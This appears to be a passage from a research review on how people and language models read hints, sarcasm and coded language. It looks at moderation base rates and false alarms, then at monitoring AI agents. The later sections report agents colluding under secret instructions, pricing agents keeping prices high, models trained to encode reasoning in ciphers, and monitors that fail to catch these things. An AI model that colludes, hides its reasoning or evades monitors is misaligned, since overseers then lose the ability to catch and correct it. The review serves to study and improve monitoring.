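The best of the tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, reached 93.3%, slightly above an untuned Llama-3.1-70B at 93.1%. The right training can evidently make up for a 35-fold difference in size, at least on questions like those in the training data. The tuned model still misread sarcasm, metaphor and exaggeration.

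It is less clear whether the benefit carries over to other material. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way. The model improved on Ruis's yes-or-no exchanges, which resembled its training data, but its score on PragMega fell from 73.4% to 69.8%.

Park and colleagues had more success by teaching models to compare what a speaker said with what they could have said. Barb would probably have said yes if she had been free to go to the party, so her mention of work makes a refusal more likely. The model writes its own practice questions, and a filter discards the lowest-rated half. The model is told to make such comparisons when answering the rest, then trains on its successful answers with the instructions removed. Finally, it gets rewards for correct answers, again as judged by the model itself.

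The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B as percentages. The third test is on metonymy, as when "the White House" means the president's staff. The middle column shows results from the same training, but with general reasoning about the speaker's meaning instead of comparisons.

| Test | Before training | General reasoning | Comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
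| Yes-or-no exchanges | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Metonymy | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The full method added 5.5 points on average, and a little under half of that gain came from the comparisons. Over repeated training runs, the model averaged 86.0%, 85.1% and 79.8% on the three tests, so it was close to human level rather than above it.

On PragMega, cases where a model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and literal errors fell from 30 to 15. But the number of unsupported inferences, where a model found a meaning that the context didn't justify, did not fall. A monitor trained this way might therefore miss fewer hints but still raise as many false alarms.

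### What the form of a test can hide

High scores don't always reflect an ability to interpret people. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested this with 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent". "The movie is good" can suggest that it isn't excellent, but people draw such inferences much more readily for some pairs than others. They usually take "some" to mean "not all", but are less likely to take "warm" to mean "not hot". A model that interprets words as people do should vary in the same way.

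Cho measured each model's preference both from the probabilities it gave to the two readings and by asking it outright. The two measures agreed only weakly. When the Qwen2 models had to choose between two sentences, they usually picked the implied reading for every pair of words, so they were highly accurate but showed none of the variation found in human answers. In the prompts that Cho prints, the implied reading is always option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" would get the same result. Larger versions of Flan-T5 did better when asked outright, but larger versions of Qwen2 didn't. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

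The way a test is set up can also make a capable model score badly. In *PRIME*, Oram, Padole and colleagues (2025) had small models judge whether a statement about a mental-health post was true, false or possibly true. Qwen3-4B scored 77% after seeing three examples, close to the human score of 78%, but 0% when told to reason step by step. Guessing would have scored about 33%, so the model must have failed to give usable answers, perhaps because the 100-token limit cut off its reasoning.

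Differences of this kind make it risky to compare scores from separate studies. Qwen3-8B scored 67.0% on the yes-or-no exchanges in Cao and colleagues' test and 80.3% in Park and colleagues'. Cao's team had turned off the model's reasoning, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Kou and colleagues turned reasoning on or off and changed nothing else, accuracy on these exchanges changed by 6.5 points, too little to rule out chance. The wording of the prompts could explain much of the rest.

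### Capability or missing information

On one view, the remaining errors are mostly failures of ability and are disappearing. In 2022 the largest untuned models barely beat guessing on indirect yes-or-no replies. By 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash matched people while using minimal reasoning, and a 14-billion-parameter model did so after extra training. These tests are all cued, but stronger models also seem to notice more without a cue. In Ahuja and colleagues' test with allegories, GPT-5 identified far more of the hidden events than GPT-5-mini without either being told to look for any. None of the scores above come from GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The trend suggests that those models would do better still, though tests on which people score 86% can't show much further progress.

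The opposing view is that some errors come from missing information, which adding parameters can't supply. Gole and Miranskyy's best model labelled the comment "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic, apparently taking it as mockery of people who distrust elections, but the correct label in the answer key is sincere. In 2016, many Americans believed the election was rigged, and many others made fun of them. The comment alone doesn't show which group the writer belonged to.

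A little probability makes this limit exact. Let m be a message and y the meaning its writer intended. A reader who sees only m can do no better than choose the likeliest meaning every time, and will then be right with probability

A = Σ P(m) × max P(y | m),

where the sum runs over all messages and the maximum over the possible meanings of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who post "the system is rigged" on a forum mean it and 40% are joking. A model that sees only those words will misjudge at least 40% of the writers, however capable it is. If it can also see earlier posts, and these settle the question for half of each group, the lowest possible error rate drops to 20%. A better model can get closer to the limit, but only more information can change it.

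Several results fit this account. Every main prompt in Sato and colleagues' study failed on a question about a teacher who says of a pupil with poor exam results, "This one is really sharp." The answer key treats the remark as sarcasm, but a teacher might sincerely disagree with the exam, and a listener would use the tone of voice to judge which was meant. In Carpenter and colleagues' test, strong models including GPT-5 missed an average of 41% of the opioid tweets after Pokémon names replaced the slang. De Kock and colleagues gave the same Llama-3.3-70B model fuller instructions and ten example posts, which roughly doubled the share of incel terms it defined correctly.

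Missing information doesn't explain every failure, though. Gole and Miranskyy's model didn't recognise the sarcasm in "I'm officially an atheist now", a reply to the news that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Hillary Clinton. The sarcasm probably depends on Freeman having played God in a film, which is public knowledge, and a stronger model might well make the connection. Developers can also let a monitor search recent posts for words it doesn't know, which would help with codes newer than its training data. Searching won't help with a code that two people agreed on in private, unless they use it often enough to reveal its meaning.

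A developer could find out whether a monitor lacks information or ability by retesting it on the messages it got wrong. If the same model gets a message right after seeing the whole thread and the writer's earlier posts, it had lacked information. If a stronger model gets it right from the original text, the first model had lacked ability. Most of the studies above allow only the second test, because their questions came with a sentence or two of context and there was no more to add.

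## From understanding a message to flagging it

A monitor that understands a veiled message still has to decide whether to flag it. A police officer may be fairly sure that a driver has just offered a bribe and still ignore the remark, because an arrest requires more than a strong suspicion. Many speakers rely on this when they hint. Whether a monitor should flag a veiled message depends on how common such messages are and how much harm missed messages and false alarms do.

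### The driver and the police officer

In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) ask why people hint when hints are inefficient and easy to misunderstand. Grice's account assumes that the speaker and hearer are cooperating, but Pinker and colleagues argue that speakers often don't know whether the hearer will cooperate, and hint to cope with that uncertainty.

Their main example is a driver who has run a red light. Some officers take bribes and others arrest people who offer them, and the driver can't tell which kind he is facing. He can accept the ticket, offer money outright, or remark that it might be best to "take care of it here". A corrupt officer will understand the remark and take the money. An honest officer may understand it just as well, but he will write the ticket because he couldn't prove in court that the remark was a bribe. The driver has plausible deniability,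 because he can claim he meant something innocent.

With invented prices of $50 for a bribe, $150 for a ticket and $1,000 for an arrest, and with half of the officers honest, the driver's costs are:

| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Offers money openly | $50 | $1,000 | $525 |
| Hints | $50 | $150 | $100 |

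If q is the share of honest officers and the bribe, ticket and arrest cost c₀, c₁ and c₂, a hint costs q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀ on average. An open offer costs q × c₂ + (1 − q) × c₀, and silence costs c₁. A bribe costs less than a ticket, which costs less than an arrest, so the hint is cheapest whenever some officers are honest and others are not.

Hinting works only if corrupt officers act on weaker evidence than honest ones. If both kinds respond in the same way in the model, and their chance of acting rises linearly with the directness of the offer, hinting is never the best choice. The driver should then offer money openly if the share of honest officers is below (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀), about 11% with these prices, and otherwise say nothing.

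Pinker and colleagues point out that honest officers have good reason to be more cautious, because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks and a false arrest could bring a lawsuit. *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) gives the example of a corrupt officer who acts when he is 80% sure and an honest one who needs to be 99% sure. The driver should choose words that leave the officer between 80% and 99% sure.

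The intended readers of a coded message are like the corrupt officer, and an overseer is like the honest one. A sympathiser who mistakes an innocent post for a signal loses little, but an overseer who makes the same mistake may delete the post or suspend its writer. The overseer could make hinting less useful by acting on weaker evidence, but this would harm innocent people who happen to use the same words.

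### Vague requests in experiments

Lee and Pinker asked 114 people to choose what a character would probably say in several situations. When the character wanted a colleague's help, between 21% and 34% chose a hint, depending on the details. The share choosing a hint was 58% for bribing a police officer, 86% for a professor threatening a student's scholarship and 91% for a sexual advance.

In a second experiment, 23 Harvard students imagined that police had stopped them in a fictional country. When more of the officers there were honest, the students preferred vaguer bribes. They also expected honest officers to arrest a hinting driver less often than corrupt officers would accept the hint, as the theory requires. No police officers took part, so this is evidence about what speakers believe.

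The students stayed fairly vague even when every officer was corrupt, which the prices alone can't explain. Lee and Pinker suggest that offering money to someone in authority is awkward, and that an explicit offer makes pretence impossible. MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?* reports a related idea from Berstler, who studies language and communication: people often follow norms of keeping quiet about what everybody knows. If so, a lack of objections to a message in a thread is weak evidence that the message is innocent.

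*What happens in vagueness* (2025) tested how people communicate when they are being watched. In an economic game, a schemer and an accomplice could coordinate to take money from a third player, the mark. Schemers were more likely to send the accomplice the message "Some things are better left unsaid" when a fourth player, the cop, was watching, and this message usually persuaded the accomplice to join in. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages. These were also vaguer when the cop was watching, and they still recruited accomplices effectively.

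Monitoring can therefore change the messages a monitor has to read. A developer who tests a monitor on messages from people who thought nobody was watching may overestimate how well it will work once people know they are being monitored. But some messages would be vague even without a monitor. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) propose that indirect wording also serves to make the proposed act seem more permissible.

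### How much evidence is enough

Bayes' rule can express the officer's decision, and the monitor's, in terms of odds. The odds that a message carries a hidden meaning are

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(message | hidden meaning) / P(message | innocent).

The last part is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people write such a message when they intend the hidden meaning than when they don't. An expression that innocent people use nearly as often provides little evidence, even if the monitor knows exactly what the code means.

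If P is the resulting probability of a hidden meaning, ignoring the message has an expected cost of P × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false. Here C_miss is the cost of missing a real case and C_false the cost of flagging an innocent message. Flagging is the better choice when

P / (1 − P) > C_false / C_miss.

An honest officer who needs to be 99% sure acts as if a false arrest were 99 times as bad as a missed bribe. The corrupt officer's 80% threshold implies a ratio of 4. If one driver in ten is trying to bribe the police, the odds before the driver speaks are 1 to 9. A remark that bribers make 36 times as often as innocent drivers raises the odds to 4 to 1, which is just enough for the corrupt officer. The honest officer would need a remark that bribers make 891 times as often. The two officers can therefore interpret a remark the same way and both be right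 to respond differently.

*Communication and deniability* points out that a speaker can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but that some denials are far more credible than others. In one of Pinker and colleagues' examples, a visitor admires a shop and says it would be a shame if something happened to it. Few innocent customers talk like that, so the likelihood ratio is high even if the visitor later denies making a threat.

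### Why most flags can be wrong

If a monitor reads 100,000 messages and 1% of them are coded, 80% recall means it catches 800 of the 1,000 coded messages. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so only about 14% of its flags are right. The table shows how this percentage changes with the base rate if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

| Share of messages that are coded | Coded messages caught | Innocent messages flagged | Flags that are right |
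|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 8 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

Whether a 14% chance justifies a flag depends on what the flag does. If it only sends the message to a human reviewer, and a missed case is 20 times as bad as a wasted review, any message with more than about a 5% chance of being coded is worth reviewing. If it deletes the post automatically, and a wrongful deletion is as bad as a miss, the monitor should flag only messages with more than a 50% chance of being coded. The monitor would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.8%, without losing recall, for half of its flags to be right at a 1% base rate.

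These figures treat all flagged messages alike. A monitor that returns a score can do better by ranking them, and one that is told where a message appeared can start from a better estimate of the base rate. "Soy" is more likely to be coded on a far-right forum than on a cooking site. Such estimates are hard to make for a new code, because nobody has yet counted how often people use it innocently.

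### Whose innocent messages get flagged

False alarms fall more heavily on some groups, so they do more damage to individuals in those groups than they would if they were spread evenly. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, contains only harmless examples, so every toxic label on them is a false alarm. A classifier used to filter training data for language models labelled 7.81% of the examples toxic, and a version of HateBERT trained on *ToxiGen* labelled 31.16%. If the second classifier's errors were independent, somebody who posted five such sentences would have an 85% chance of at least one false flag.

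Reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but other slang was sometimes rated just as toxic. One term is a misogynistic insult in mainstream English but high praise in queer slang, and the classifiers probably scored it only as an insult. Both classifiers are small, older systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to current language models.

Reclaimed slurs are like dog whistles in reverse, because outsiders hear an insult where insiders may hear affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. Members of the communities concerned had labelled the posts. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

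In several earlier studies, definitions helped models find codes, but they helped little when Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The models' justifications changed more than their decisions. A definition can include solidarity among a word's uses without showing whether a particular writer is using it that way.

The test was hard because 141 of the 300 posts came from DynaHate, whose contributors wrote partly to fool detectors. Some systems return only a label such as "unsafe", which Chance and Chang counted as "derogatory", although the system might have flagged the post for something else. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

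The annotators often disagreed too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the labels, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. No system could have matched every annotator. Still, for the n-word and f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to what annotators said they would report if the writer were an outsider than if the writer belonged to the group.

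Dialect can cause similar errors. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. Every post in their own test contained a slur, so the results can't show how much of the error on posts from Black communities comes from dialect rather than the slur.

People also use codes to protect themselves or to get around a crude filter. Firoozfar and colleagues found the three emojis for "porn star" on TikTok, where a search for the plain term returned no results. Their taxonomy deliberately leaves out people's reasons for using a code and the subject they are hiding. Someone discussing their own self-harm may disguise words in the same ways as someone selling drugs.

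A detector built on this taxonomy can therefore correctly identify a post as coded and still give an overseer no reason to act. For an overseer looking only for harmful codes, every harmless coded post the detector flags is a false positive, so the false-positive rate could be much higher than in a test that counts every coded post as a correct detection.

### Two posts with monkey emojis

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on two posts containing coded racism in *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). One was a Brazilian video in which characters labelled Barcelona and Real Madrid argue over who owns a monkey. Its text mentioned boys rising in Brazilian football, and its caption was a single monkey emoji. The other was a comment on an Irish video that condemned racism. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys,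 using emojis in place of the word "monkeys".

Meta's software identified both posts as possible violations but took no action. A classifier rated the Brazilian post acceptable and couldn't confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was English. Users reported the posts and appealed when Meta rejected their reports, but human reviewers left both posts up. Meta removed them only after the Board took the cases, and blamed ambiguity, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance and a routing fault that had sent the Brazilian post to someone who didn't know Portuguese.

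Some of this caution was deliberate. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations "to minimize the risk of wrongful takedowns". That risk exists because people also use the monkey emoji innocently. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the emoji that had drawn the most engagement over a year, and most were about monkeys, memes or pranks. In posts about Black people, some writers used the emoji as an insult, some to condemn racism, and others appeared to be Black users joking about themselves.

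The Board still ruled that both posts should be removed. It relied on the long history of monkey insults against Black footballers, the video that the Irish commenter was answering, and the rest of the wording. The emoji alone was weak evidence, but very few people would have written the whole message in that setting without meaning it as a racist insult.

Language models played no part in the original decisions. Meta now uses them to recheck posts, mainly those that other systems have flagged for removal. This can keep innocent posts from being deleted, but it wouldn't have caught these two, because the first system hadn't flagged them for removal. In an April 2026 update to *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta said that it would also use more advanced AI, alongside classifiers and human review, to keep up with code words, slang and changing emoji meanings.

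Meta also makes the opposite mistake and removes posts that its rules allow. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five such posts, which the company later restored. In one, a drag queen in Greece used a slur self-referentially. Another told the story of a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose name includes a word that is also a caste slur. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) covers an earlier case, in which an account about queer life displayed derogatory Arabic words in a post and Meta removed it. The Board found that three separate moderators had wrongly judged that the post broke the rules.

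A list of banned words can be wrong. In a case from Kenya, Meta classified a word as a slur in January 2024, then removed a comment that used it and penalised the writer. It took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Oversight Board asked about it, and restored the comment. The Board selects disputed cases, so this case does not show how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong.

### Human review, context and milder responses

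People can check the flags to remove false alarms, but this takes time. At one minute each, the 5,750 flags in the 1% example would take 96 hours to review and yield 800 coded messages. At a base rate of 0.1%, 85 hours of review would yield only 80. *Making FETCH! Happen* uses a score that favours precision for this reason. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the Brazilian, Irish and Arabic cases show, especially when they don't know the language or the code.

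A second model can reduce the workload, with some loss of recall. If it kept 90% of the correct flags in the 1% example and rejected 80% of the wrong ones, reviewers would receive 1,710 messages, 42% of them coded. But overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%. The real gain could be smaller, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

Information about the writer could help people and models interpret a post. Earlier posts might show whether somebody repeats a slogan to mock it, and readers might take a slur differently if the writer belongs to the group it targets. But to know that, a platform would have to collect or guess users' race or sexuality, which could endanger them if the data leaked or a hostile government demanded it. Anyone can also claim to belong to a group, and the Board couldn't verify who was behind the self-mocking emoji posts.

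Knowing the writer's group may also resolve less disagreement than one would hope. When Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report a post, agreement was 0.15 when they assumed the writer was an outsider and 0.18 when they assumed the writer was an insider. Annotators who shared an identity still had different experiences of the words.

An overseer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A wrongful notice does less harm than a wrongful removal, so a weak suspicion might justify asking the writer to reconsider, while deletion would require much stronger evidence. The Board encourages Meta to explore such measures for ambiguous posts, and Meta says that Instagram may notify users of a flag and let them delete the post themselves.

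Milder measures have drawbacks too. The message may stay visible, and the Board thought labels or warning screens would have given too little protection in the two emoji cases. Someone trying to evade the monitor also learns from a notice that the latest wording failed, and can try again with something vaguer, much as a driver in Pinker and colleagues' account tests an officer by starting with the weather and moving towards a bribe one remark at a time.

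## What this means for monitoring AI agents

Language models learn to write from human text, so an AI agent can hint, joke and use coded words much as people do. A monitor that reads an agent's messages can therefore make the same mistakes it makes with human posts, such as taking a sarcastic remark about a safety check literally. But agents also differ from people in ways that affect monitoring, and some of what an overseer needs to know about them never appears in their messages.

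### How agents differ from human writers

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor and the agent it watches may have learned the same codes from the same text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) report possible evidence of this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. After they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, other GPT-4.1 models recovered more from the text than GPT-5 models did, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference. A monitor that resembles the agent may also share its blind spots. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list collusion between a monitor and the model it watches among the other ways that monitoring can fail.

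A monitor that reads an agent's whole transcript has more context than a moderator who sees a single comment. But the transcripts METR investigated often ran to millions of tokens, and in one that long, the message that explains a puzzling remark may be hundreds of pages earlier.

Agents that work together can also develop their own vocabulary within a single task. In *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of how language models develop codes, a field observer reports a fault and an engineer replies with a compact coded procedure. A leak might become "LI". Such shorthand can be an innocent way to save words, but no glossary could list it in advance. A monitor with the full transcript might work out the code from its early uses, provided the agents developed it in writing.

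*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes systems whose agents pass each other KV caches instead of text. These caches are stored results from text that a model has already processed. Exchanging them lets the agents share more information, but nobody else can read the exchange.

Agents are in one respect easier to monitor than people, because developers can sometimes read an agent's chain of thought or measure activity inside the model, which platforms can't do with their users. But this advantage is fragile. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in the chain of thought during training, a model may learn to hide its intentions while behaving just as badly. Users of algospeak similarly respond to moderation by disguising what they say.

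Few studies have tested monitors on irony or dog whistles in agents' transcripts, so scores on human posts are only indirect evidence of how well a monitor would interpret agents. The closest direct evidence comes from tests of collusion, in which agents secretly work together towards a goal their overseer has not approved.

### Why collusion monitors can look better than they are

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents, all copies of the small open model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option without being noticed. When there were two or more such agents, they could also talk in private.

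Earlier tests compared colluders with honest agents who had no secret instructions, so a monitor could do well just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added honest groups that resemble colluders. In some, agents coordinated privately for a legitimate reason. In others, agents refused instructions to collude, or openly preferred the option that colluders would have pushed.

A published monitor that uses a probe to read each agent's internal activity did no better than guessing at telling agents that colluded from agents that refused. Mohsin and Rahman measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.46 when the honest agents were refusers. A second published method, which the researchers rebuilt, flagged 88% of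 colluders but also 85% of refusers, much like a reader who accuses everyone who knows the second meaning of "cosmopolitan" of using it as a dog whistle.

The timing of a test can also make a monitor look more useful than it is. A simple rule that flagged a committee if anyone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but detected nothing beforehand, when an overseer could still have stepped in. The next table shows the share of collusion attempts that several monitors caught before the vote, at a 1% false-positive rate.

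| Monitor | What it read | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, asked directly | public messages | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, asked directly | public messages | 10% |
| Classifier trained on word counts | agents' messages | 20% |
| Probe trained by the published method | internal activity | 6% |
| Probe trained with the look-alike groups | internal activity | 86% |

The two language models in the table are most like the monitors that read human posts. The researchers gave them a strong cue by asking whether each agent was secretly coordinating, but they still missed at least three-quarters of the attempts. If one committee in a hundred were colluding, only about a fifth of Mistral's flags would be correct.

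The monitors would have missed some attempts even if they had interpreted the messages better. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, so the monitors had little or nothing to interpret. To estimate how much the agents' public positions revealed, Mohsin and Rahman labelled the option that each message supported and trained a classifier on the labels, which caught only 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper limit for text monitors, but the word-count classifier and both language models caught more, so the messages must have contained other clues.

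The hidden attempts were also the least successful. They made up 19% of the attempts in which every colluder voted for the target, so a text monitor has more evidence to use in the most damaging cases. The two language models were also small, and the researchers didn't test the largest commercial models as judges.

All of these colluders were following instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to another team's transcripts, where agents had colluded without instructions, it did no better than chance. A simple word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents had discussed their collusion openly. An overseer who assumes that colluders always hide their collusion might choose the wrong monitor.

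Agents may not need a private channel to find each other, since some could recognise a shared aim from remarks that monitors mostly did not flag, as Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?*

### Collusion with nothing to decode

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a word, simply by watching each other's prices and declining to undercut them. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether the reasoning of AI pricing agents would reveal this. Two or three copies of the same model set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds and wrote out their reasoning before each choice. The researchers measured collusion as

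Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit under normal competition and π_M is their profit if they acted as a single monopoly. A score of 0 means ordinary competition, 1 means perfect collusion, and a negative score means a price war.

Lee and Park also checked whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it matched what the agents did. For structural faithfulness, they compared the influences an agent described, such as a rival's price affecting its own, with the influences that statistical tests found in the market data. These are results for some of the nine models:

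| Model | Collusion, two sellers | Collusion, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 described what influenced its prices more accurately than any other model, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. An honest seller would also write that it was responding to a rival's price, so such reasoning may contain no hidden meaning for a monitor to decode.

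Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and did worse on structural faithfulness, but it stated its intentions most openly. When it wrote that it meant to cooperate with its rival, it generally set its prices accordingly. A monitor could understand these statements without being able to interpret hints, but it would need a policy stating that cooperation between competitors is a problem, because "cooperate" sounds harmless in most other settings.

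Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the chain of thought can't be the only safeguard against collusion. That seems right for GPT-5, but their results are more encouraging for Claude. They measured how well the models' reasoning matched their behaviour but didn't run a monitor on that reasoning, so the study doesn't show how much collusion a monitor would have caught. The three-seller scores also come from only six runs per model, and Claude Sonnet's varied widely.

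Lee and Park recommend checking the prices themselves, for example by looking for prices that stay above the competitive level. This works whether or not the agents describe what they are doing. But it needs data from the whole market, and it may not show which agent is responsible.

Some oversight failures have simpler causes. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents in the hack that METR investigated, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

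### How researchers score legibility

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, describes a method in which a language model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning. Gibberish gets 0, text that is only partly understandable gets 2, and text that is easy to follow throughout gets 4. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer the chain of thought includes.

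The team scores reasoning only on difficult problems that the model solved. A model might solve an easy problem without the written reasoning, and its reasoning on a problem it got wrong might be muddled simply because it couldn't solve it. To check the grader, the team garbled good chains of thought with ciphers, random words and an invented language. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%, depending on the method. In 2025, five models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

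These scores don't measure whether a reader would notice a second meaning. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails when tracking coin flips. Both are ordinary English words, so reasoning that used them could score well for legibility even if the reader didn't know what they stood for. Conversely, a chain of thought in Chinese gets 0 if the prompt was in English, although most language model monitors could read it. The Google DeepMind team also points out that the scores describe models' normal behaviour and don't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

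### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They argue that monitoring depends on five conditions and propose one disclosure for each.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure | What the three developers did |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for hard tasks | Outside access to raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design | Developers in a METR pilot shared raw reasoning under agreed terms |
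| People can read the reasoning | Average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Google DeepMind used this measure, and the others used different ones |
| The reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | OpenAI and Anthropic published some results, but nobody published a full set |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | All three published detection results from different tests |
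| The reasoning helps the monitor | Detection with actions only, reasoning only, and both | All three compared monitors with and without the reasoning |

Developers use different tests, so it's hard to compare one company's models with another's. Most of the results also come from private evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

The disclosures show that the high scores from 2025 are a poor guide to the newest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing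 out its reasoning. A model's written reasoning can therefore be clear even if it leaves out more of the model's thinking than earlier models' did.

OpenAI also found that Astra was considerably better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to hide anything, but that a model would probably need it to deliberately mislead a monitor.

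### Telling the monitor what to look for

Cues help models find coded language in human posts, but a developer monitoring agents may not know what coded language to describe. DogBench gave its judge model the hidden meaning of each dog whistle in the prompt, but nobody can write such an entry for a code that two agents have just agreed on.

Asking a monitor directly whether agents are colluding isn't enough. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) ran 50 simulated markets, including some where two sellers shared a secret code and some where one openly stated its intentions to the other. A monitor that read only one of those two sellers' messages answered "no" for every market. Another that read all the sellers' messages flagged nine of the ten markets that had no collusion. Neither monitor could tell the different kinds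 of market apart.

More specific guidance might work better. An overseer could require agents to define any shorthand in plain words when they first use it, and instruct the monitor to flag undefined terms. This would make innocent shorthand easier to read, but it would help less against agents that gave an ordinary word a second meaning, because the word would not appear to need a definition.

### Testing what a message does to its receiver

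If a message contains a code, it should be more useful to a reader who knows the code than to one who doesn't. Anwar and colleagues turned this idea into a test. The overseer gives the same task to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability, with and without the message, and calculates

gap = (R_with − R_without) − (T_with − T_without).

R is the receiver's score on the task, and T is the trusted model's score. A positive gap, where R is higher than T, suggests that the message contains something only the receiver can use.

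In the coin-flip experiment, one model had learned two code words for heads and two for tails. Reading its own coded reasoning raised its accuracy at naming the coin's final side by 52 percentage points. The same text raised accuracy by 37 points for a model that had learned half of the code words, a gap of 15, and by only about four points for a model that had learned none, a gap of 48. The gap shrank when the researchers made a trusted model reason for longer, because it worked out the code more often.

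Hints that any capable reader can understand produce no gap in accuracy between a trained model and an untrained one. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, but with a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. An untrained model predicted the loan decisions from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, at 88%. An overseer who relied only on comparing the two models' accuracy would miss the bias, although an ordinary monitor might notice the tone.

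The method works only if the overseer can replay the message safely and the message affects behaviour soon enough to measure. The result also depends on the task, because a message can hide one fact while stating another openly. The trusted model must be about as capable as the receiver, since a weaker one may gain more from the message simply because it needs more help. So far the team has tested the method only on codes that researchers created, because current models have limited ability to invent their own.

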